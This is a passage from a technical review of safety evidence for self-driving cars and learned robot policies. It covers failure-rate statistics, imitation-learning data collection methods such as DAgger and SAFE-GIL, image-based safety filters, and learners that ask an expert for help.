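The public accounts don't specify how many times Waymo's cars approached a bus during the four hours in Austin, or whether the cars were driving themselves. If each of the two cars had made one approach every two minutes, they would have made 240 in total. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.25%. A car that wrongly passes one bus in 200 would have a 30% chance of getting through all 240 approaches without a mistake, so a session of this length can't show that a rare fault has been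 fixed, though it can reveal a common one.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and have the same mix of conditions as real driving. A hundred approaches to the same bus in the same car park are not independent evidence about buses on a busy street at dusk. If a fault appears only in heavy rain, a million dry trials won't reveal it. The unusual events that WOD-E2E searched for make up only about 0.03% of the miles in real driving.

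Changing the policy is just as much of a problem. Waymo's driving system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The release that caused the school-bus fault came out in August, and the first known incident followed on 22 September, soon after most cars had received it. The earlier miles were evidence about the new release only to the extent that Waymo could show it behaved like the earlier versions.

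### Rare harms take hundreds of millions of miles

For harms per mile, the same calculation uses distance instead of the number of trials. If a harm happens at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$, which falls to 5% when

$$m \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, and at that pace would take about two years and eight months. If one death occurred, even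 one the car did nothing to cause, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

These distances are only enough to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The relative uncertainty of a count of $k$ independent events is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ at 95% confidence, so an uncertainty of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 85 years at two million miles a week.

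The table applies the $3/\lambda$ formula to the rates in this section.

| Harm | Rate to rule out | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence of the Cruise collision, pessimistic estimate | 1 per 10 million miles | 30 million |
| Recurrence of the Cruise collision, optimistic estimate | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million |
| Road death, human rate used by RAND | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

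No developer can realistically drive that far after every software update. Safety cases therefore also rely on simulation, component tests and less severe events, such as minor crashes and hard braking. The less severe events happen often enough to count, but reducing them doesn't always reduce deaths.

### What crash comparisons show

Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare, and Waymo's record on them is good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared driverless Waymo cars in four cities with human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or worse. In response to the Austin violations, Waymo gave The Independent a similar figure of 12 times fewer pedestrian-injury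 crashes than the human benchmark. The researchers worked for Waymo, but small errors in the benchmarks are unlikely to explain differences this large.

The study provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would average only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a record of zero deaths could easily be luck. The study's mileage also ends in January 2025, so it doesn't cover the release with the school-bus fault, which came seven months later.

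A count of zero can be misleading. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (2024), an earlier study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, also peer-reviewed, found no bodily injury claims against Waymo over 3.8 million driverless miles. The human baseline was 1.11 claims per million miles. The observed reduction was therefore 100%, but by the $3/n$ rule the true rate could have been as high as 0.79 per million miles, so the data supported a reduction of at least 29%. The later study covers about 15 times as many miles, which makes it much stronger evidence.

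Raw crash counts are harder to interpret. The Texas Tribune found that Austin had recorded two crashes involving self-driving cars in 2024, while federal data showed up to two dozen. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes of all kinds that year. Neither self-driving count gives a crash rate without the number of miles driven.

Waymo's injury record is good evidence that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance, but it isn't evidence against the complaint about school buses. A car that passes a stop arm without hitting anyone doesn't add to the injury count, and encounters with stopped school buses make up so little of the total mileage that even a high failure rate there might barely change the average injury rate.

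The relevant measure is violations per stopped bus encountered. Human drivers also do badly on this measure. Austin's 519 school buses all have cameras, which now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. The 24 by Waymo cars are a small share of that, but whether Waymo does better or worse than people depends on how many stopped buses its cars encountered, and neither the company nor the district has published that number. NHTSA would need the same number for the months before and after November 2025 to determine how much the update reduced the risk.

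## How far can better data collection close the gap?

Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau warned in *ALVINN* that a network learning from a human driver would also need to see how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. The paper described a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images because real ones were hard to collect in enough variety.

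*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau's 1990 follow-up, solved this by generating the missing views. A person drove for about five minutes, and software shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 m to one side or pointing up to 6° off course. A simple steering model then labelled each new image with the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for.

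In the earlier lane example, a single synthetic view from 25 cm to the side would rule out the policy that steers outwards. But the label for that view comes from a formula. A formula works for an empty road but is much harder to write for a junction full of traffic, so later methods use labels from the expert instead.

### Letting the policy choose the states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the learned policy drive and collects labels wherever it goes. Ross and colleagues define it as a loop:

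1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and store the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may control some steps in early rounds so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never visit.

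Behaviour cloning's extra cost can reach $T^2\varepsilon$ over a task of $T$ steps. DAgger's guarantee is better because it concerns errors in the states the policy itself visits. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on all the states from $N$ rounds. Each new policy is the best fit to everything collected so far. Over many rounds, the policies' average error, with each policy measured on its own states, approaches $\varepsilon_N$ or falls below it. At least one policy must do as well as the average, and for that policy

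$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}.$$

As before, $u$ is the most harm that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's. DAgger also can't supply information that the policy's sensors miss, such as the child behind the parked van.

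The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, a condition neural networks generally don't meet, and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The original experiments needed far fewer. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering for each image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15.

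In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, a position for which it had no examples. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those positions with actions for getting out. After 20 rounds, the best version travelled an average of 3,030 units through stages about 4,250 units long.

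These results show that labelling the right states matters more than adding labels in familiar ones. The results also depended on failures having little consequence, since the game put the kart back in the middle of the track when it fell off.

### When the expert takes over

On a real road, somebody has to take control before the policy crashes. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second neural network to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. When the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those states go into the new training data. The threshold was 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, which initially marked about a fifth of the examples as unsafe.

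Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with a program as the expert. Before any new data was collected, the policy drove perfectly by their measures when the expert could step in. The expert did so 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of data collection, the policy drove perfectly by itself. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of added examples. But the test covered only three laps on each of three tracks, and a policy that fails on one lap in four would still have a 7.5% chance of completing all nine.

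SafeDAgger's definition of "safe" is also narrow. Zhang and Cho compared only the steering and ignored the brake, so a policy that drives straight at a stationary lorry counts as safe if the expert would have steered straight and braked.

A policy can also agree with the expert by luck. Suppose five networks trained on the same data propose braking at 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 m/s². Their average is 3, and if the expert also chooses 3, the difference is zero. Yet the networks disagree so widely that none of them can have learned much about this state. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore let the policy act only if it passes two tests:

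$$\|\bar a - a^*\|^2 \le \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{Var}(a) \le \chi.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the networks' average action, $a^*$ is the expert's, and $\tau$ and $\chi$ are thresholds. On an inverted pendulum, the variance test allowed the policy to act mainly near states in the data. The comparison with the expert also allowed it to act in scattered, often dangerous regions where its action happened to be close to the expert's. On a simulated running robot, the variance test produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training, but the experiment measured the robot's score and did not strictly define safety.

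EnsembleDAgger assumes that experts avoid danger and that unfamiliar states therefore tend to be the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when the task leads close to danger. If a driver parks 20 cm from the same wall every evening, that position becomes very familiar, but a small error there still damages the car.

In some recent robot systems, including the one for which Guo and colleagues trained their correction network, a person decides when to take over from the policy. That person supplies labels exactly where the policy was about to fail, but needs time to notice the problem. If the car in the earlier example coasts towards the wall from 45 m at 20 m/s, a supervisor has a quarter of a second to start braking fully. A cautious supervisor will step in much sooner, so the data will contain few states where recovery is only just possible.

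### Pushing the expert towards danger

Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, collect those states by disturbing the system while the expert is in control. They start from the recovery value $V(s)$ described earlier, add an imaginary opponent who can alter each action by a limited amount, and calculate the disturbance $d^*(s)$ that lowers the value fastest. During a demonstration, the system executes

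$$\pi^*(s) + d^*(s),$$

but the dataset stores the expert's own choice, $\pi^*(s)$. The expert has to keep steering away from obstacles, and the learner sees how. The limit on the disturbance varies at random from step to step, so the opponent doesn't always push as hard as it can.

The researchers tried this on a simulated wheeled robot avoiding obstacles and on a simulated aircraft that had to stay on a runway using camera images. Larger disturbances made the learned policies safer, as the table shows. A failure means that the robot collided with something or the aircraft left the runway. Each cost is an average over the safe runs only.

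| Task | Largest disturbance, as a share of the steering limit | Runs that failed | Cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| Robot | 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| Robot | 60% | 7% | 3,156 |
| Aircraft | 10% | 66% | 9.5 |
| Aircraft | 30% | 63% | 12.6 |
| Aircraft | 50% | 11% | 14.1 |

The robot's cost depends partly on its distance from the goal, and the aircraft's is its mean squared distance from the centreline. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the rising costs to the training data, which contain more examples of escaping danger and fewer of doing the task well. Part of the rise may instead occur because a safer policy also completes harder runs, which raise its average cost. With the smallest disturbance, only a third of the aircraft's runs were safe, and those probably began from the easiest positions.

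The final test of SAFE-GIL used a real quadrotor and five demonstrations by a human pilot on two obstacle courses. Ordinary behaviour cloning crashed in 11 of 20 flights over four courses, two of them new, while SAFE-GIL crashed in none. This is a large improvement, although 20 flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

Ciftci and colleagues found that disturbances of 20% to 30% of the control limits best balanced safety and performance, but at 30% the aircraft still left the runway in 63% of runs. If the disturbance is too strong, the expert may fail to recover, and the demonstration then ends in a crash instead of showing how to avoid one.

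### Random disturbances

Calculating the worst disturbance requires a model of the system, but random disturbances can be enough to stop copying errors from growing exponentially. Zhang and colleagues showed this in the same paper as their result on action chunking. Their method is to record about half the demonstrations normally and add random noise to the executed actions in the rest. As in SAFE-GIL, the dataset stores the action the expert intended. The developer collects all the data once, before training, and never has to run a partly trained policy.

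Let $E_{\text{data}}$ be the policy's total squared copying error on this mixture, $\sigma$ the size of the noise, and $E_{\text{use}}$ the total squared gap between the policy's run and the expert's, with each step's gap capped at 1. Then

$$E_{\text{use}} \;\le\; K\,T\,\frac{E_{\text{data}}}{\sigma^2},$$

where $K$ depends on the system but not on the length of the task. The result requires smooth dynamics, a smooth expert who reliably brings the system back, and noise below a certain size. It also applies to systems that are unstable when left alone.

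The noise doesn't have to reach every possible state, because it affects the system through the actions, just as a policy's errors do. The system therefore amplifies both in the same directions, and the expert gives the most corrections where small errors grow most. On a simulated running robot, one round of noisy collection did about as well as DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, because its poor early policies led the robot into unhelpful states.

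Ciftci and colleagues, by contrast, found that random noise did not make their policies safer. The two results are compatible because they concern different distances from the expert's path. Suppose an expert corrects a tenth of a car's offset from the centre of its lane at each step. Random pushes of about 10 cm partly cancel out and typically leave the car 23 cm off centre, while 10 cm pushes that always go the same way eventually move it a metre off. Random noise therefore teaches a policy to stay close to the expert's path, but the expert will rarely demonstrate how to escape a danger a metre away.

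| Method | Who acts during collection | Where the new labels are | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images (ALVINN) | Expert | Beside the expert's path | A formula for the correct action |
| DAgger | Mostly the policy | Wherever the policy goes | An expert who can label while not in control |
| SafeDAgger | Policy, or expert when the predicted difference is large | Where the policy is likely to differ from the expert | A reliable predictor of differences |
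| EnsembleDAgger | Policy, or expert when either test fails | Mostly at the edge of familiar states | Experts who keep away from danger |
| SAFE-GIL | Expert, with the worst disturbance | Near known hazards | A model of the system and a defined failure set |
| Random noise | Expert, with random disturbance | Close to the expert's path | Smooth dynamics and an expert who recovers |

### Recording the recovery without the mistake

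A driver could also create recoveries by deliberately drifting out of the lane and steering back, but the developer would then have to delete the drift from the recording and keep only the return. Otherwise the policy would also learn from the steering that started the drift. Suppose the driver is starting a drift in 5% of the frames where the car is centred. A policy that samples from the recorded actions will start a drift in about 5% of such frames, and a policy trained on squared error will steer slightly outwards in all of them.

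The same rule applies when software adds the disturbance. When Zhang and colleagues stored the noisy actions as labels, the robot's learned running policy performed disastrously. When they stored the intended actions under the same noise, performance improved. Clean labels don't fully solve the problem, because noise also moves the whole trajectory away from the expert's normal path, so the recipe includes undisturbed demonstrations too.

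Human takeovers also need careful labelling, because the seconds before a takeover usually contain the robot's mistake. If the entire run is labelled a successful demonstration, a policy trained on it will learn the mistake along with the human's correction.

### Experts who aren't in control

DAgger avoids this problem by storing the expert's answer instead of the policy's action. But while the policy drives, the expert's steering wheel has no effect on the car. Drivers normally turn the wheel a little, feel the car respond and adjust. Without that response, they may keep turning, and the computer will record far too sharp a correction. Zhang and Cho, citing earlier work with drones, warn that people can't drive well without this feedback and that constant labelling exhausts them.

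Neither of their points came from their own experiment, where the expert was a computer program and could not get tired. The kart game experiment used human labels, and its policy still stayed on the track, so imperfect labels don't always ruin the method. They are a greater risk in an emergency, when the correct action depends on how the vehicle is responding at that moment. Takeovers and disturbed demonstrations give the expert real feedback, but they also put a real vehicle in danger.

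Even ordinary demonstrations contain bad labels. Drivers occasionally steered the wrong way for a moment while training ALVINN. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore replaced some stored images at random so that the training set wouldn't gradually fill with examples the network couldn't learn.

### Coverage and its limits

The computation needed for deliberate coverage rises steeply with the number of variables. For the wheeled robot, which has three, Ciftci and colleagues calculated the worst disturbance on a grid of about a million points in 17 seconds. At the same speed per point, a grid of the same resolution for six variables would take about 200 days. For the quadrotor, which has six, they used a neural network to approximate the worst disturbance. DAgger and random noise avoid the grid because they only visit states near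 the paths that the policy or the expert takes.

But those paths still have to cover the right conditions. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a street, such as whether it is dark or wet or whether a bus has stopped, can combine in more than a million ways. Varying one of them teaches a policy little about the others. ALVINN's shifted images varied the van's position, but on one dirt road the network had learned to steer by a ditch that was always on the right. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

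SAFE-GIL pushes the expert only towards hazards that someone has put in the failure set. If that set contains only walls, the opponent will never create a situation like the Cruise crash. DAgger needs no such list because running the policy exposes its mistakes, but only in situations that arise during those runs. If a hazard occurs once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive three million miles for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Waymo borrowed school buses to collect data in Austin only after its cars had illegally passed stopped buses in traffic.

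## Can a policy recognise unfamiliar states and respond safely?

Developers can't collect labels for every hazard before a policy goes into use, so some add a *safety filter*, a component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe. The filter has to detect danger early enough to prevent harm, and then find a safer action. In a self-driving car, for example, it has to detect an obstacle while the brakes can still stop the car in time.

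### A filter that works from images

The *latent safety filter* developed by Nakamura and colleagues applies the recovery definition of safety to camera images, as in the earlier example of a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. They built it in four steps:

1. Record the robot behaving both well and badly. For the sweets, they recorded 1,000 trajectories of random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one.
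2. Train a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. Label images as failures or not, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures. People labelled the spilled sweets by hand. In a simulated task with blocks, a rule counted a block as fallen if it had tipped to within 57° of the ground.
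4. Calculate the recovery value $V(z)$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so that the trial and error happens in predicted futures and not on the robot. This also produces a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest value.

When the robot is running, the world model predicts the latent state that the policy's proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

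The labels mark only visible failures, and the value calculation extends them to the earlier states that lead to those failures. In one simulated run, a robot knocked over two blocks while reaching for a third. The classifier recognised the failure at step 28, when the blocks were down, but the value had already turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip.

To test the filter on a real robot, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy. People demonstrated lifting the bag by its closed end, which would normally tip the sweets out, but they had sealed the opening from the inside, so no demonstration contained a spill. With an open bag, the resulting policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. The filter reduced this to 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a policy trained on good demonstrations, which spilled one sweet in 15 lifts with or without it.

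The same filter worked on Skittles bags in new colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one kind, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it.

### When the filter's own model is wrong

The filter evaluates an action by the future its world model predicts, so it can fail in unfamiliar states, just as the policy can. Sometimes it fails by being too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car that only drove straight or turned left, the filter treated states as unsafe if the car could avoid a collision only by turning right.

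The opposite error, mistaking an unsafe action for a safe one, is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data included no drives into one of two danger zones. The model predicted that a car entering that zone would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

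Their filter therefore treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure in itself. Several networks predict the next latent state, and a score $u$ measures how much they disagree. The score leaves out randomness that the networks agree on. If they all predict that a block could land anywhere within 2 cm, $u$ is low, but if each confidently predicts a different place, $u$ is high. The new safety margin is

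$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose the classifier gives a state a comfortable margin of 0.8, but $u$ is 1.5 and $\epsilon$ is 1. With $\kappa=1$, the new margin is −0.5, so the state counts as a failure. The value calculation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar transitions before it reaches them.

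Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses trajectories held back from training. With 99 trajectories and an allowed error of 5%, for example, they would give each trajectory a disagreement score and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. In a simulated driving test, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

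In a harder simulation, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Learned from successes only, every failure treated as unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% |
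| Uncertainty-aware | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Uncertainty-aware, but also counting ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The uncertainty-aware filter reduced failures by a third compared with the original, but most of that reduction came from runs that ended without finishing the task. The filter that learned only from successes failed more often, so failure labels still helped. Even with the uncertainty-aware filter, a fifth of runs failed. A world model can make wrong predictions even in familiar states, and networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

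### Why yes-or-no labels give poor guidance

A filter that switches completely to its fallback policy can prevent harm but also stop the robot from doing its job. A less disruptive filter would choose the acceptable action closest to the one the policy proposed. This requires a measure of how much safer one action is than another, which a yes-or-no label doesn't provide.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, traced the problem to the classifier. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same score to every safe state, then drops abruptly at the edge of failure. The value function inherits this shape, so all the available actions look about equally safe until the last moment. The paper proves that

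$$L_V \le L_\ell \,\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\},$$

where $L_V$ and $L_\ell$ are the steepest slopes of the value function and the classifier. $L_f$ limits how strongly the dynamics amplify differences between states, and the discount factor $\gamma$ has to be small enough that $\gamma L_f<1$. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it shows that a smoother classifier allows a smoother value function, not that a steep one always does damage. The evidence of damage comes from the experiments.

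LatentCBF addresses this without new labels. During training, it picks points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalises the classifier when its slope there differs from a chosen value. In a driving simulation, this reduced the largest step-to-step jump in the classifier's score by 86%. LatentCBF also trains the filter's value function on equal numbers of actions from the fallback policy and the task policy. The original value function learned mostly from the fallback policy's actions, so it was unreliable for the task policy's actions, which are the ones it has to judge.

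While the robot is running, LatentCBF considers thousands of possible actions and picks the one closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_f)-\epsilon\big).$$

Here $a_f$ is the fallback policy's action, $\epsilon$ is now a small safety margin, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $a_f$ scores 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.9, and the margin is negligible, then any action that scores at least 0.72 is acceptable.

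Another experiment with the sweets used a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag. Without a filter, it spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials and succeeded in the other 38%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials. LatentCBF also prevented every spill, and the robot lifted the bag in 80% of trials. The 60 trials used only three starting positions, and the policy never spilled any sweets from one of those positions, so the trials don't show how the filter would handle a new bag or an unusual grip.

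*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a score for how closely the current state resembles an image supplied by the user. For example, a robot sweeping a table could keep objects out of one area today and a different one tomorrow, without retraining. The definition of harm then depends on the image the user chooses and on the similarity threshold.

### Keeping a policy near its data

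All these filters except the one trained only on successes need examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) uses only safe demonstrations and aims to keep the system in states like those in the demonstrations. Its method, the iDBF mentioned earlier, creates "unsafe" examples by simulating actions that the demonstrator would be unlikely to take. The filter then changes the policy's action only as much as needed to satisfy the learned barrier function.

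Two simulations tested the filter on very crude controllers. In the first, the controller steered straight towards its goal even if an obstacle was in the way, and the filter cut the share of time spent in collision or out of bounds from 46.7% to 0.28%. In the second, the controller drove straight ahead in a corridor with corners, and the filter cut the share of time spent in collision from 81% to 1.56%. A simpler filter, which rejected any action the demonstrator was unlikely to take, reduced these figures to 2.48% and 8.78% at its strictest setting, but it changed the controllers' actions much more. The barrier function probably did better because it accounts for whether the system can stay near the data after the next step. It comes with no guarantee, however, because training checks the barrier conditions only at a limited set of points.

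Ahmed and colleagues include a robot's position in the familiar region if the goal is in the camera's view and the image resembles those from the demonstrations. To judge positions the robot never visited, they reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and generate the image the camera would record there. A recovery controller steers the robot back when it approaches the edge of the region.

They tested this on two policies, Diffusion Policy and a variant called Crossway Diffusion, in a simulated lifting task and a real sweet-sorting task. The table gives success rates without and then with recovery. The disturbed runs combined unfamiliar starting positions, pushes during the task and new objects in the scene.

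| Policy | Normal conditions | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, simulated | 68% → 99% | 35% → 89% |
| Crossway Diffusion, simulated | 92% → 100% | 48% → 90% |
| Diffusion Policy, real robot | 70% → 85% | 45% → 83% |
| Crossway Diffusion, real robot | 60% → 87% | 42% → 84% |

These are large improvements, but they fall short of the "execution guarantee" the paper defines, which means that a policy that stays in the region always reaches the goal eventually. The real robot still failed in 13% to 15% of runs with recovery under normal conditions. The mathematics shows that a controller can keep the robot inside the region, but the policy's success there is an assumption, based on the idea that familiar images lead to familiar behaviour.

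*TAIL-Safe* tests this assumption by running the policy. Its score combines whether the object is visible, whether the policy can recognise it and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. To train the score on failures without risking the real robot, *TAIL-Safe* ran the policy about 500 times per task in a virtual copy of the scene built from 100 photographs, with shifted objects and added noise. About 40% of the runs failed. When an action's score turns negative, the filter adjusts the action in small steps towards a higher score.

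On a real robot, with objects moved up to 5 cm and turned up to 30°, success rose from 20–25% to 100% in both tasks. Each result with the filter comes from 50 runs, so the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The virtual copy also slightly overestimated success, predicting that some grasps would work when they failed in reality.

*TAIL-Safe* also shows why detection and recovery need separate tests. A barrier function trained on yes-or-no labels recognised unsafe actions very well. But its score was almost flat in 97.4% of unsafe cases, so it gave no useful direction for correcting the action, and recovery worked only 6.9% of the time. Disagreement between five copies of the policy was close to random guessing at detecting unsafe actions, because the copies tended to produce the same wrong action. Disagreement is therefore a more useful warning about a world model's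 predictions, as in the filter by Seo and colleagues, than about a policy's choices.

### Familiar, finished and safe

A filter that keeps a robot close to its demonstrations is only as safe as those demonstrations. The demonstrations with the sealed bag contained no spills, so the filter would guide the robot to the closed end of an open bag. Castañeda and colleagues assume that no demonstration passes through a state from which failure is certain, and they leave the demonstrator to ensure this. The assumption still allows lucky demonstrations, such as those of the 49 drivers who braked late on a dry road.

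This kind of filter can also reject harmless actions. If all the recordings show fast driving, it may speed up a car that is approaching the wall at walking pace.

Ahmed and colleagues and *TAIL-Safe* both report how often the robot finishes its task, which is not a direct measure of safety. It suits a task like picking up a glass, where failure may mean breaking it. But by this measure, a robot succeeds if it knocks over a candle while delivering the glass, and fails if it stops because a child has reached across the table. The familiar region that Ahmed and colleagues calculate does not measure harm either, apart from a check that the gripper stays above the table. The experiment with LatentCBF is more informative about safety because it counts spills and unfinished lifts separately. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot succeeded in 38% of trials with or without it,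 so the success rate alone would not have shown the filter's benefit.

### Asking when the models disagree

A policy can also respond to an unfamiliar state by asking an expert for help. Most theory about learning from an expert assumes that the learner can start again after a mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that never can. The environment can behave in any way, and the expert can act at random and take the whole history into account. The main assumption is that the expert's policy is on a known list of candidates. The list may be infinite, and could include every computer program that runs within a certain time limit.

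The learner gives each candidate a starting weight and updates the weights whenever the expert acts. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep a candidate if its weight is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to let the expert choose.

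Suppose a car is approaching a wall and two candidate models of the expert remain. In one, the expert brakes 90% of the time and coasts 10%. In the other, the expert brakes 60% of the time and coasts 40%. The learner brakes with probability 60%, coasts with probability 10% and asks the expert with probability 30%. If the first model is correct, the car coasts 13% of the time, which is 1.3 times the expert's own rate. The learner's choices account for 10% and the expert's for the other 3%.

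In general, if the true policy $\pi^d$ is among the remaining candidates and $\theta$ is the probability of asking, the total probability of action $a$ is at most

$$\pi^d(a) + \theta\,\pi^d(a) = (1+\theta)\,\pi^d(a).$$

The learner can therefore never be much more likely than the expert to take a dangerous action at any one step. Small increases in risk compound over a long run, so it matters how quickly the learner's questions to the expert become rare. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of asking tends to zero. They also proved that, with high probability, an event that would be very unlikely with the expert in control has a limited probability with the learner in control. The result applies to any event, so nobody has to define "dangerous" in advance. But if the expert often does something harmful, the guarantee doesn't protect against it.

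In a toy example, the learner recommended restaurants to three travel-agency clients who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. It had about half a million candidate policies. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the expert about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Most steps required no recommendation. On those that did, the learner asked about 4% of the time. In practice, the difficulties are keeping track of all the candidates and choosing $\alpha$, which should be several orders of magnitude smaller than the true policy's starting weight. The developer has to guess that weight.

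### When one mistake is final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how much help a learner needs when a single mistake can be irreparable. At each step, the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Let $\mu_t(x_t,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step after action $a$. The learner never observes this probability. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $y_t$ the learner's action, the learner's shortfall over $T$ steps, called its regret, is

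$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The products are the mentor's and the learner's chances of getting through the whole run. Here, the total added risk has to tend to zero, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step does. A learner that makes 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million meets the ordinary standard, because its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

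The learner also has to be able to transfer what it learns between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

In other words, using the mentor's action from a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as using the mentor's action for $x$ itself.

Whether this holds depends on how the mentor behaves. The car in the earlier example needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so coasting for one half-second step is safe at 50 m or more but makes a crash certain at any shorter distance. If the mentor always coasts until 50 m, copying at 49.9 m what it did at 50.1 m lowers the chance of survival from 1 to 0. The same drop occurs between any two distances on either side of 50 m, however close they are, so no value of $L$ works. A mentor that starts braking at 80 m avoids this problem, because coasting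 for one more step at 79 m is still safe. A mentor with a safety margin is therefore better to learn from, even if both mentors always stop in time.

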